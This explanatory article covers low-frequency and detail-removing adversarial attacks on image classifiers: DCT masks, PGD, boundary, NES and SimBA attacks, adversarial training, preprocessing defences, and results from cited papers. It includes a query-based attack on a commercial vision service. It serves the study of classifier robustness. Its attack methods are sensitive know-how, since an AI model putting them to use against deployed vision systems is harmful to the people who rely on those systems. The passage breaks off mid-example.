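# Low-frequency and detail-removing adversarial attacks on image classifiers

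## What do frequency, perturbation and defence mean for an image classifier?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. The classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of numerical operations whose weights a developer has fitted to labelled photographs, and it takes each image as a grid of numbers. People normally see the same dog or lorry in the altered image as before. Most attacks add a faint, grainy pattern. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) explain in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that the space of possible pixel changes is so large that it contains many that work, and an unrestricted search almost always ends at a grainy one.

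Two less familiar kinds of attack avoid grain. A low-frequency attack adds a smooth pattern, such as a slight brightening that fades in and out across a quarter of the picture. A detail-removing attack coarsens or deletes texture already in the photograph, such as the strands of an animal's fur. The two are easy to confuse because both can leave an image free of visible noise, but the first adds gradual variation, while the second removes mostly fine variation. Developers designed and tested many defences against grain, so it is an open question how well those defences work against either attack.

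### Frequency

The frequency of a pattern in an image is how quickly its brightness or colour varies from place to place. A sky that shades from pale to deep blue has low frequency; grass, hair and camera noise have high frequency. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) makes this exact by rewriting an image as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. For a square image $X$ of $d \times d$ pixels, with all indices running from 0 to $d-1$, the weights (or coefficients) are

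$$V_{p,q} = \sum_{m,n} c_p(m)\, c_q(n)\, X_{m,n}, \qquad c_p(m) = s_p \cos\frac{\pi p\,(2m+1)}{2d},$$

where $s_0 = \sqrt{1/d}$ and $s_p = \sqrt{2/d}$ for every other $p$. Each coefficient measures how strongly the image matches one pattern. The index $p$ counts the half-waves from top to bottom and $q$ those from left to right, so $V_{0,0}$ reflects average brightness and the coefficients with large indices reflect the finest detail. The inverse transform adds the patterns up again:

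$$X_{m,n} = \sum_{p,q} c_p(m)\, c_q(n)\, V_{p,q}.$$

For a colour image, the transform is applied to each colour channel separately. The sum of the squared coefficients equals the sum of the squared pixel values, which is the image's energy. The transform can be reversed without losing information, so an attacker can edit coefficients instead of pixels and then convert the result back into an image. The attacker can use a frequency mask, a grid of zeros and ones that sets which coefficients may change, or quantisation, which rounds coefficients to coarser steps, as in JPEG compression.

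The discrete Fourier transform does the same with complex-valued waves, so each coefficient gives both the strength of a wave and the position of its crests. Researchers on adversarial attacks use both transforms, and the choice matters little for telling smooth patterns from fine ones.

The energy in a natural photograph is spread very unevenly across these patterns. *Spatial regularities*, an online text on image statistics, notes that the light at one point tends to resemble the light at another. Every cosine pattern except the constant one has positive and negative parts that cancel over a uniform patch. So when the values in an 8 × 8 block are nearly equal, the DCT puts almost all the information into a few low-frequency coefficients and leaves the rest at or near zero, as WhyDoMath's *Image Compression* shows.

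Measurements on whole photographs show the same thing. Koch, Denzler and Redies (2010), in *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art*, plotted power (squared amplitude) against frequency on logarithmic axes and found an average slope of −2.03 for 208 photographs of natural scenes. This means power falls roughly as one over the square of the frequency, so a pattern ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power. Power fell more steeply for objects (−2.75), plants (−2.90) and faces (−3.54). *Multiscale relevance of natural images* (2023) reports an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for patches of a single photograph of savanna in Botswana.

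A rough calculation shows how heavily a photograph's energy is concentrated at low frequencies. The number of distinct waves grows in proportion to frequency, while the power of each falls with the square of frequency, so every doubling of frequency holds about the same total energy. In an image 512 pixels wide, the range from 1 to 256 cycles contains eight doublings, and the range from 1 to 32 cycles contains five. Leaving aside average brightness, about five eighths of the energy is therefore in about one sixty-fourth of the components. A filter that discards the finest components removes little of a photograph's energy, but it may affect a classifier rather more, since energy does not measure how much a classifier relies on a component.

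### Perturbations and attacks

A perturbation $\delta$ is the attacked image minus the original, pixel by pixel. In a low-frequency attack it is the smooth pattern that the attacker added; in a detail-removing attack it is the missing texture with its sign reversed. To keep the change small, researchers usually set a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, a ceiling on the size of $\delta$ under one of two norms:

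$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The l-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any pixel value, while the l2 norm adds up the changes over the whole image. Typical l-infinity budgets are small. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 8/255 of the full brightness range, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) uses 16/256. Neither norm measures frequency, so a smooth perturbation and a grainy one can have exactly the same size under both.

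Within the budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the classifier's loss, the number that training drives down and that grows as the classifier moves away from the right label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels indicates in which direction to nudge each one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it once, moving every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ up or down. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

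$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back within the budget if a step exceeds it. Under an l-infinity budget, the projection clips the change to each pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$ in magnitude.

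PGD became the standard test largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The evidence is good for the small images they used, which were handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), but it cannot rule out rare, isolated perturbations that are far more damaging.

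PGD as described is a white-box attack: the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. An attacker without that access has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and tries it on the target, which often works because different networks tend to make related mistakes. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits many images to the target and uses the outputs, which may be class scores or only the final label. A white-box attack on a standard network for ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) may need as few as ten gradients, while Guo and colleagues estimate that attacks without gradients usually need 10,000 to 100,000 queries.

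The choice of substitute model also matters. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares 36 models and finds that perturbations transfer much better when computed on adversarially trained models than on ordinary ones. Tramèr and colleagues had found the reverse for their early adversarially trained models, whose gradients were a poor guide to effective perturbations.

The attack success rate is the share of test images to which the classifier assigns a wrong label that the attacker wants. Any wrong label counts in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. Some papers instead report the classifier's total error on attacked images, which should be compared with its clean error, the share of unattacked images it gets wrong. In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, had a clean error of 22.0% and an error of 51.2% under the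 strongest of their transfer attacks, an increase of about 29 percentage points.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacked images. *Defense That Attacks* still describes it, at the end of 2025, as the most reliable defence. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

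In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation of each image that raises the loss the most. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses weights that keep the loss low on the perturbed images. In practice, a program alternates between the two, attacking a batch of training images and then adjusting the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly.

How well this works depends on how well the program solves the inner problem. In multi-step PGD training, the program runs PGD afresh against the current model. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step white-box PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so training against PGD lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage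 points. The defence also required a large network, because small ones trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

PGD training multiplies the computation needed for every update, and early attempts to apply it to ImageNet failed. Developers therefore tried training on single-step attacks, but this made models look more robust than they were. Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 model trained this way. A single-step white-box attack produced an error of only 26.6%, but adding a small random step before the same attack raised the error to 64.8%. Training had made the loss surface curve sharply around each training image, so the gradient there pointed in a useless direction, an effect called gradient masking. Many damaging perturbations remained within the budget, but the attack used during training failed to find them.

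Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes many of the attacked images from other, already trained models whose weights stay fixed. For each batch, the program randomly picks either one of these models or the model in training as the source. Developers can save time by computing the fixed models' gradients in advance, and the new model cannot weaken attacks computed on other models. An Inception ResNet v2 network trained this way had a clean error of 20.2% and an error of 27.0% under the worst transfer attack, compared with 34.5% after ordinary single-step training and 44.4% with no defence. The training did not help against multi-step white-box attacks, for which Tramèr and colleagues report error rates similar to those of the earlier model with the masked gradients. "Adversarially trained" can describe models of very different strength, so a result against an ensemble-trained model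 does not carry over to a PGD-trained one.

In principle, the min-max formula covers smooth and grainy perturbations, because an l-infinity budget allows both. A model that kept its loss low for every $\delta$ in $S$ would resist a low-frequency attack of the same size. Actual training covers only the perturbations that the training attack finds. A detail-removing attack may lie outside $S$, since flattening a strong texture can change individual pixels by more than $\varepsilon$.

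### Preprocessing defences

A preprocessing defence cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. If $h$ is the classifier and $g$ the cleaning step, the system outputs $h(g(x))$ for an image $x$. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five such steps on ImageNet. JPEG compression and reducing pixel values to 3 bits both remove small variations by rounding. Cropping and rescaling the image shifts the perturbation out of position. Total variation minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the simplest image consistent with them. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a library of a million clean patches.

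Without a defence, the attacks fooled the network almost every time. Averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40–60% of attacked images, and total variation minimisation or quilting did so for 30–40%. The ceiling was 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images. These gains are considerable, but the attackers had access only to the network and did not know about the defence, and their attacks were of the ordinary, grainy sort.

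Several of these steps in effect keep low frequencies and suppress high ones. This should help against the usual attacks, which Chen and colleagues find mainly change the middle and high frequencies. When they filtered PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks rose from zero to a peak of around 40%. Filtering is less suited to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, because the low and middle frequencies of the attacked images already reduced their accuracy.

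A row of eight pixels shows why a filter treats perturbations of equal size so differently. Suppose one attacker adds 4 to every pixel and another alternately adds and subtracts 4. The defence replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average.

| Perturbation | l-infinity norm | l2 norm | After averaging pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +4, +4, +4, +4, +4, +4, +4 | 4 | √128 ≈ 11.3 | +4 everywhere |
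| +4, −4, +4, −4, +4, −4, +4, −4 | 4 | √128 ≈ 11.3 | 0 everywhere |

The two perturbations are the same size under either norm, but their DCTs differ. The uniform perturbation consists entirely of the constant pattern, while about 82% of the alternating perturbation's energy is in the highest-frequency of the eight cosines. Averaging removes the alternating perturbation but leaves the uniform one unchanged.

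An attack can also remove detail. Suppose the clean row itself alternates between 96 and 104, and an attacker flattens it to 100 throughout. The perturbation is +4, −4, +4, −4 and so on, identical to the one that averaging erased earlier. Averaging can't undo this attack, because the flattened row stays at 100. It also turns the clean row into the same flat 100, so if the classifier relied on that texture, the defence does the same damage as the attack.

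## How does an attack confine itself to low frequencies?

An attacker can keep a perturbation smooth by building it only from slowly varying cosine patterns. Guo and colleagues introduced this method in 2018, mainly so that an attacker who can query a model but cannot see its internals would need fewer queries. They tested it on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, without adversarial training, so their results describe undefended models of that period.

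### Building a smooth perturbation

The attacker picks a ratio $r$ between 0 and 1 and applies a frequency mask to the DCT coefficients of the perturbation. Only the top-left block of $rd \times rd$ coefficients, which holds the slowest patterns, may vary, and all the others stay at zero. The inverse transform then turns the coefficients $v_{p,q}$ into a pixel pattern:

$$\Delta_{m,n} = \sum_{p<rd}\;\sum_{q<rd} c_p(m)\, c_q(n)\, v_{p,q}.$$

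In a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high, an unrestricted attacker can vary 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. With $r = 1/8$, the block measures 28 × 28, which leaves 3 × 28 × 28 = 2,352 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. The highest-frequency pattern along either side of the image has 27 half-waves, with about eight pixels between a crest and the next trough, so the perturbation looks like soft patches of colour.

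Since the DCT preserves energy, the attacker can apply an l2 budget to either the coefficients or the pixels. An l-infinity budget is more awkward because clipping a smooth pattern at $\pm\varepsilon$ leaves kinks, which contain higher frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, remove those frequencies by applying the mask both during the search and after it, but this filtering can push a few pixels back over the limit.

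### The low-frequency gradient

An attacker with access to the model needs the gradient with respect to the coefficients that may vary. Let $\ell$ be an adversarial loss, which falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. The attacker tries to lower it, whereas PGD raises the training loss $L$. Each pixel of $\Delta$ is a weighted sum of coefficients, in which $v_{p,q}$ has the weight $c_p(m)\,c_q(n)$. By the chain rule,

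$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_{p,q}} = \sum_{m,n} c_p(m)\, c_q(n)\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Delta_{m,n}}, \qquad p, q < rd.$$

The right-hand side is the formula for the DCT, with the pixel gradient in place of the image. The attacker can therefore compute the pixel gradient as usual, take its DCT and crop the result to the top-left block, which adds only one transform per step.

Suppose the gradient over a row of four pixels is (6, 2, 4, −4), and the attacker keeps only the first two of its four coefficients, 4.0 and about 6.0. The inverse transform of these two gives roughly (5.9, 3.6, 0.4, −1.9). The jagged gradient becomes a smooth slope with 72% of the original energy.

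### What the restriction costs

An unrestricted attacker can also use every low-frequency perturbation, so the restriction can never reduce the size of the smallest perturbation that works. Guo and colleagues measured how much larger it becomes. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, a white-box method that looks for an image $x'$ close to the original $x$ by minimising

$$\max\Big(Z(x')_y - \max_{k \neq y} Z(x')_k + \kappa,\; 0\Big) + \lambda\, D(x, x').$$

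Here $Z(x')_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$, and $y$ is the true class. The first term reaches zero once a wrong class outscores the right one by the margin $\kappa$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the distance $D$ between the two images. The results below give the mean squared error, the average squared change to a pixel value.

| Ratio $r$ | Block per colour channel | Search dimensions | Mean squared error | Attack success rate |
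|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrestricted) | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 1/8 | 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 1/16 | 14 × 14 | 588 | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 7 × 7 | 147 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.0% |

At $r = 1/8$ the attack still succeeded on every image, with 2.5 times the mean squared error, or about 1.6 times the l2 norm. Guo and colleagues call such perturbations near-optimal, which slightly overstates how small they are, though they found them imperceptible at all four ratios. Below 1/8 the block starts to have too few usable patterns, but 147 numbers were still enough to fool the network on more than half of the images. The error is slightly lower at 1/32 than at 1/16, possibly because the average leaves out the harder images on which the attack failed.

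An attacker who has the gradients of an undefended model gains nothing by making the perturbation smooth. Sharma and colleagues tested a different white-box attack on NASNet, another undefended ImageNet network, and the low-frequency version did worse than the unrestricted one.

### Why random search becomes cheaper

Smoothness helps when the attacker has no gradient and must try directions at random. Guo and colleagues first tested this without any search. They drew random noise from the low-frequency block, scaled it to a fixed l2 norm, added it to an image and checked whether ResNet-50 mislabeled the result. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the noise succeeded most often at ratios $r$ around 1/8 and least often at $r = 1$, which is equivalent to ordinary pixel noise.

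They suggest that networks learn to respond to low frequencies because most of the content of a photograph is there. A short calculation shows what this would mean for an attacker. A small perturbation changes the loss by roughly its inner product with the gradient $g$. If the attacker draws random noise of length $s$ from a subspace of $n$ dimensions, the typical change is

$$\frac{s\,\rho\,\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\|\text{part of } g \text{ inside the subspace}\|_2}{\|g\|_2}.$$

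In the full space, $\rho = 1$ and $n = 150{,}528$. At $r = 1/8$, $\sqrt{n}$ is one eighth as large, so smooth noise has the greater effect if the low-frequency block holds more than one eighth of the gradient's length. A randomly chosen subspace of the same size would hold almost exactly one eighth, so reducing the number of dimensions gains nothing by itself. Sharma and colleagues confirmed that masks for middle, high or random frequencies work less well than the low-frequency mask.

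Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, prove a similar result for an attacker who sees only the final label. The attacker begins with an image on the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. The attacker then queries the model with $B$ randomly perturbed copies and averages the perturbations, giving each one a plus or minus sign according to the label that comes back. This average is an estimate of the gradient. For very small, mutually orthogonal perturbations, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is

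$$c_n\, \rho\, \sqrt{B/n}, \qquad \tfrac{2}{\pi} < c_n < 1.$$

With 100 queries in the full space of 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is only about 0.02, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Li and colleagues report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions reached $\rho = 0.5$ and raised the cosine to about 0.06. Their formula gives about 0.04, but 0.06 would fit if the subspace held half of the gradient's squared length. Even 0.04 is double the full-space cosine. Because the cosine grows with the square root of the number of queries, $B$, an attacker using the subspace could match the full-space cosine with a quarter of the queries.

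### The boundary attack and the NES attack

Guo and colleagues built the restriction into two existing query-based attacks. The boundary attack comes from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, and needs only the model's final decision. The attacker starts from random noise that the model already mislabels and draws it gradually towards the photograph. Each round has the following steps:

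1. Add a little random noise to the current image.
2. Move the result back onto a sphere around the photograph, so that it is no farther away than before.
3. Take a small step towards the photograph.
4. Query the model, and keep the new image only if its label is still wrong.

If the label is right, the query is wasted and the attacker has to draw new noise. The low-frequency version draws its noise from the top-left block of DCT coefficients. A larger share of these draws keeps the wrong label, so the image approaches the photograph in fewer rounds.

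The best ratio differs between images. With a large ratio $r$, the perturbation shrank quickly for about 2,500 rounds and then stalled. With a small $r$, it shrank more slowly at first but ended up smaller. Guo and colleagues therefore started parallel runs with ratios of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 and repeatedly dropped the less successful half.

An attack counted as successful once the mean squared error fell below 0.001, which is a typical change of about 3% of the brightness range. Among successful runs, the median number of queries fell almost fourfold, from 4,020 to 1,128. Part of this reduction has little to do with frequency. The original attack makes two queries per round, one after adding noise and one after the step towards the photograph. The low-frequency version makes only one, because its noise has a fixed size and needs no separate check. Measured in rounds, the medians are about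 2,010 and 1,128, a factor of 1.8. In a stricter test, both versions had to reach an average l2 norm of 6.98. The original needed 14,217 queries on average and the low-frequency version 2,926, a factor of about 4.9 in queries and 2.4 in rounds.

The natural evolution strategies (NES) attack suits an attacker who can see the model's scores. At the current image $z$, the attacker tries $N$ noise patterns $\eta_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and estimates the gradient as

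$$\frac{1}{N\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z + \eta_i)\, \eta_i.$$

A pattern that produces a high loss gets a large weight, and the attacker steps the opposite way. If all the patterns are smooth, their weighted sum is smooth too, so the attacker only has to replace the noise with smooth patterns.

In targeted attacks, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, again a factor of 1.8, and the success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. Guo and colleagues used $r = 1/2$ for these attacks, which leaves 37,632 dimensions and permits half-waves as short as two pixels. The perturbations were therefore much less smooth than at $r = 1/8$, and the result is better evidence about the effect of leaving out the very finest patterns than about the effect of using only broad ones.

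### Adding one cosine at a time

Several of the same researchers published a simpler attack, SimBA, in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019). At each step, the attacker picks an unused pattern at random from a fixed set and adds it to the image with a step size of 0.2. If the model's probability for the true class falls, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise the attacker tries subtracting the pattern, and discards it if that fails too. Because the patterns are mutually orthogonal and have unit length, $T$ accepted steps of size $\varepsilon$ produce a perturbation with an l2 norm of exactly $\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon$.

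In plain SimBA, each pattern is one colour value of one pixel. In SimBA-DCT, each pattern is a cosine from the lowest eighth of the frequencies, and the attacker adds slightly higher frequencies if these cosines run out. On ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the true-class probability for 98% of the sampled low-frequency cosines, compared with 73% of the single-pixel patterns. The low-frequency steps also lowered that probability by more on average.

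| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SimBA (pixels) | SimBA-DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: median queries | 944 | 582 |
| Untargeted: average queries | 1,665 | 1,283 |
| Untargeted: average l2 norm | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Untargeted: success rate | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Targeted: median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| Targeted: average queries | 7,899 | 8,824 |
| Targeted: average l2 norm | 9.53 | 7.04 |
| Targeted: success rate | 100% | 96.5% |

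The two columns differ almost only in frequency, so they isolate its effect better than the comparison with the boundary attack does. The saving is smaller here, with the median number of queries falling by 38% in untargeted attacks and 31% in targeted ones. The average for targeted attacks rises, because a few images took SimBA-DCT a very large number of queries. For some images, the low frequencies seem to contain no adequate perturbation towards the chosen class, as the Carlini-Wagner results at small ratios also suggest.

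The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide: SimBA-DCT needed 353 queries on average, and plain SimBA needed 322. Guo, Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of dimensions, since a random search wastes fewer queries in a small space.

### Getting past JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction

Smooth perturbations should also survive preprocessing that removes fine noise. Guo and colleagues tested this by preprocessing ResNet-50's inputs with either JPEG compression at quality 75 or rounding of pixel values to 3 bits. They ran both versions of the boundary attack against each defence, using 1,000 images that the network still classified correctly after preprocessing.

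The original attack made no progress against either defence. It depends on small random changes that sometimes flip the label, and rounding erases many of these changes before they reach the network. The low-frequency version brought the average mean squared error down to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, although the attacker did not know which defence was in place. That barely meets the threshold for success, which the same attack reached on the undefended network after a median of only 1,128 queries.

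Guo and colleagues expected this result because denoising steps rarely change low frequencies. This explanation fits JPEG well, since a pattern with half-waves longer than eight pixels is almost flat or gently sloping within one of JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks. Such a pattern mainly changes the block's first few coefficients, which JPEG usually rounds least.

Rounding to 3 bits, by contrast, treats every pixel separately, regardless of frequency. It leaves eight levels about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale, so a change of 8 disappears at most pixels whether the pattern is smooth or grainy. A smooth pattern probably survives rounding because it pushes neighbouring pixels the same way. Those near a rounding threshold all cross it in the same direction, which shifts the average colour of the patch. A grainy pattern pushes pixels across in opposite directions, so the shifts largely cancel.

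Neither defence used adversarial training, and both protected an ordinary network. The tests do cover attackers who query the defended system, which Guo, Rana and colleagues did not test.

Guo and colleagues tried the low-frequency boundary attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for an image. On a photograph of a dog, the attack changed the top label from "dog breed" to "close-up", and the perturbation was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The original boundary attack had not produced a small enough perturbation after 8,000. These results come from sample images, but Guo, Gardner and colleagues later tested the service on 50 images. Within 5,000 queries, the low-frequency boundary attack succeeded on 25% of them and SimBA on close to 70%. SimBA uses the confidence scores that the service returns, which evidently helped more in this case than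 restricting the perturbation to low frequencies.

### Other ways to keep a perturbation smooth

Instead of using the DCT, an attacker can blur the perturbation, or the gradient at each step, with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Sharma and colleagues note that an entry that blurred the gradient won an attack competition in 2018.

A Gaussian filter has no sharp cut-off. One with a standard deviation of two pixels keeps about 93% of the amplitude of a wave 32 pixels long, 29% at 8 pixels and less than 1% at 4 pixels. It weakens fine patterns but does not fully remove them, so an attacker can partly offset this by starting with a stronger fine pattern. The attacker can also vary as many values as without the filter.

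Downsampling followed by upsampling reduces the number of values the attacker has to choose. The attacker sets values on a coarse grid and fills in the pixels between them by bilinear interpolation, which blends the nearest grid values in proportion to distance. The resulting perturbation is smooth except for slight creases along the grid lines, which contain some high-frequency energy.

These differences seem to matter little in practice. Sharma and colleagues tried a Gaussian filter over 7 × 7 pixels and bilinear resizing, and saw the same trends as with the low-frequency DCT mask. Li and colleagues compared bilinear upsampling with the DCT in targeted attacks on ResNet-18, a smaller undefended network, using a 56 × 56 grid or block in each colour channel. Within 5,000 queries, the attack brought the mean squared error below 0.001 for 40% of image pairs with upsampling and 42% with the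 DCT, compared with 16% without a restriction. There were only 50 pairs, so the two methods differ by a single pair. A subspace built from the gradients of five other networks took far more preparation and did no better, reaching that error for 36% of pairs.

More recent attacks use frequency to decide where to begin a search. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured how sensitive models are to noise at each frequency. They divided 1,000 ImageNet images into small blocks, took the DCT of each block and disturbed one coefficient position at a time. The loss generally rose most for low frequencies and least for high ones, though it did not fall steadily in between. This held for ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network.

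An attacker can draw random noise whose strength at each frequency matches the variation in the photograph. Photographs vary mostly at low frequencies, so the noise does too, and generating it requires no queries. On ResNet-50, perturbations in the direction of this noise crossed the decision boundary at an average l-infinity norm of 0.078 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise.

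The photograph's statistics are only a rough guide to a model's weak points. For the brightness channel, their correlation with the measured sensitivity was 0.81 for the transformer but 0.03 for ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues also keep only the sign of the noise at each pixel, which turns gradual changes into patches with hard edges. The perturbation therefore also contains high frequencies, so the method borrows from low-frequency attacks but is not strictly one.

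## Did the first adversarially trained ImageNet models resist low-frequency attacks?

None of the low-frequency attacks described so far was tested on an adversarially trained network. In 2019, Sharma and colleagues tested a low-frequency attack on the strongest adversarially trained ImageNet network released by the time of a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. With ten gradient steps, the attack fooled this network on 94% of images, compared with 98% for an undefended network. An attack that was not restricted to low frequencies fooled the defended network on 96% of images in the same number of steps, so the training had not made it robust to ordinary attacks either. The low-frequency attack had a clear advantage over the unrestricted one in harder conditions, such as when the attacker could take only one step, did not know about a preprocessing defence or had to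 compute the attack on a different model.

### Four masks of equal size

Guo and colleagues had reported that a low-frequency search needs only a quarter to a half as many queries as an unrestricted one, and other researchers had found that smooth perturbations transfer better between models. This may be because low frequencies are unusually effective, or because any restriction helps by leaving the attacker fewer numbers to choose. Sharma and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using four frequency masks that keep the same number of components from different parts of the DCT grid.

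Their images are $d = 299$ pixels wide and high, which gives 89,401 coefficients per colour channel. Each mask keeps about $n^2$ of them, with $n$ set to 256, 128, 64 or 32. The low mask keeps every coefficient whose indices $p$ and $q$ are both below $n$. The high mask deletes a square of side $k$ at the low-frequency corner and keeps the rest, so $k$ has to satisfy

$$d^2 - k^2 = n^2, \qquad k = \sqrt{d^2 - n^2}.$$

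The detailed results use $n = 128$, which keeps 128²/299², or about 18.3%, of the components. The masks then work out as follows.

| Mask | Components kept at $n = 128$ |
|---|---|
| Low | Both indices below 128 |
| Middle | Larger index between about 191 and 229 |
| High | Larger index of about 270 or more |
| Random | About 29 rows and 29 columns of the grid, drawn at random |

The low-frequency mask had the highest success rate of the four masks in every setting, against both defended and undefended models, so a smaller search space is not an advantage by itself.

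At $n = 128$, however, the "low-frequency" mask still permits fairly fine patterns. The finest has 127 half-waves across 299 pixels, or about 2.4 pixels each, while at $n = 32$ no half-wave is shorter than 9.6 pixels. The middle mask contains only patterns that are very fine in at least one direction, with half-waves of about 1.3 to 1.6 pixels. None of the masks isolates the range between 128 and 191, so the comparison cannot show exactly where the advantage of low frequencies ends.

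### The attack and its targets

Sharma and colleagues used the momentum iterative method, the best attack in the 2017 competition. It works like PGD, except that each step follows a running combination of the current and earlier gradients, which makes the search less likely to settle on a poor local solution. To restrict the attack, they apply the mask $m$ inside the loss and differentiate through it:

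$$\nabla_\delta L\big(\theta,\; x + M(\delta),\; y\big), \qquad M(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(m \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry, so $M$ deletes the forbidden components and turns the remainder back into pixels.

They attacked 1,000 images from the competition's development kit. The untargeted attacks had an l-infinity budget of 16/255 and took either one step or ten. With one step there are no earlier gradients to combine, so the attack is the same as FGSM. Targeted attacks are much harder with 1,000 classes, so they had a budget of 32/255 and took ten steps.

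The main target was the Inception ResNet v2 network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with ensemble adversarial training. The four best defences in the competition all included this network. The undefended target, NASNet, has a different architecture, so adversarial training may not be the only cause of any difference in how the two networks responded to the attacks.

### White-box results

The success rates below are for white-box attacks, with $n = 128$ for the low-frequency versions.

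| White-box attack | Defended, unrestricted | Defended, low-frequency | NASNet, unrestricted | NASNet, low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 1 step | 11% | 43% | 49% | 42% |
| Untargeted, 10 steps | 96% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Targeted, 10 steps | 42% | 56% | 64% | 64% |

Mistakes on clean images can explain only a few percentage points of these figures, because some transfer attacks on the same defended network succeeded on just 6% of images.

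When both attacks took a single step, the low-frequency attack had nearly the same success rate on the defended network and NASNet, at 43% and 42%. The unrestricted attack's success rate fell from 49% on NASNet to 11% on the defended network, where the low-frequency attack therefore did almost four times as well. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had reduced the model's vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies and had left it almost as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as before.

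That description fits the single-step results, but an attack with ten unrestricted steps fooled the defended network on 96% of images. The training made damaging perturbations harder to find in one step but did not remove them.

### Why a restricted attack can win

It may seem odd that an attacker does better with fewer options. Let $S$ be the set of all perturbations within the budget and $S_{\text{low}}$ the low-frequency ones among them. Every member of $S_{\text{low}}$ also belongs to $S$, so for any image

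$$\max_{\delta \in S_{\text{low}}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Likewise, if smooth perturbations within the budget can fool the network on 43% of the images, the best unrestricted attack must succeed on at least 43%. The unrestricted attack reached only 11% because it searched poorly, missing successful perturbations for at least 320 of the 1,000 images. Nine more steps were enough to find most of them. In the targeted case, a well-run unrestricted attack should reach at least 56%, not 42%.

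A small invented example shows how a search can go wrong in this way. Suppose an attacker can add a fine pattern with strength $a$ and a smooth one with strength $b$, both between −1 and 1, and that the loss rises by

$$5b + 10a - 20a^2.$$

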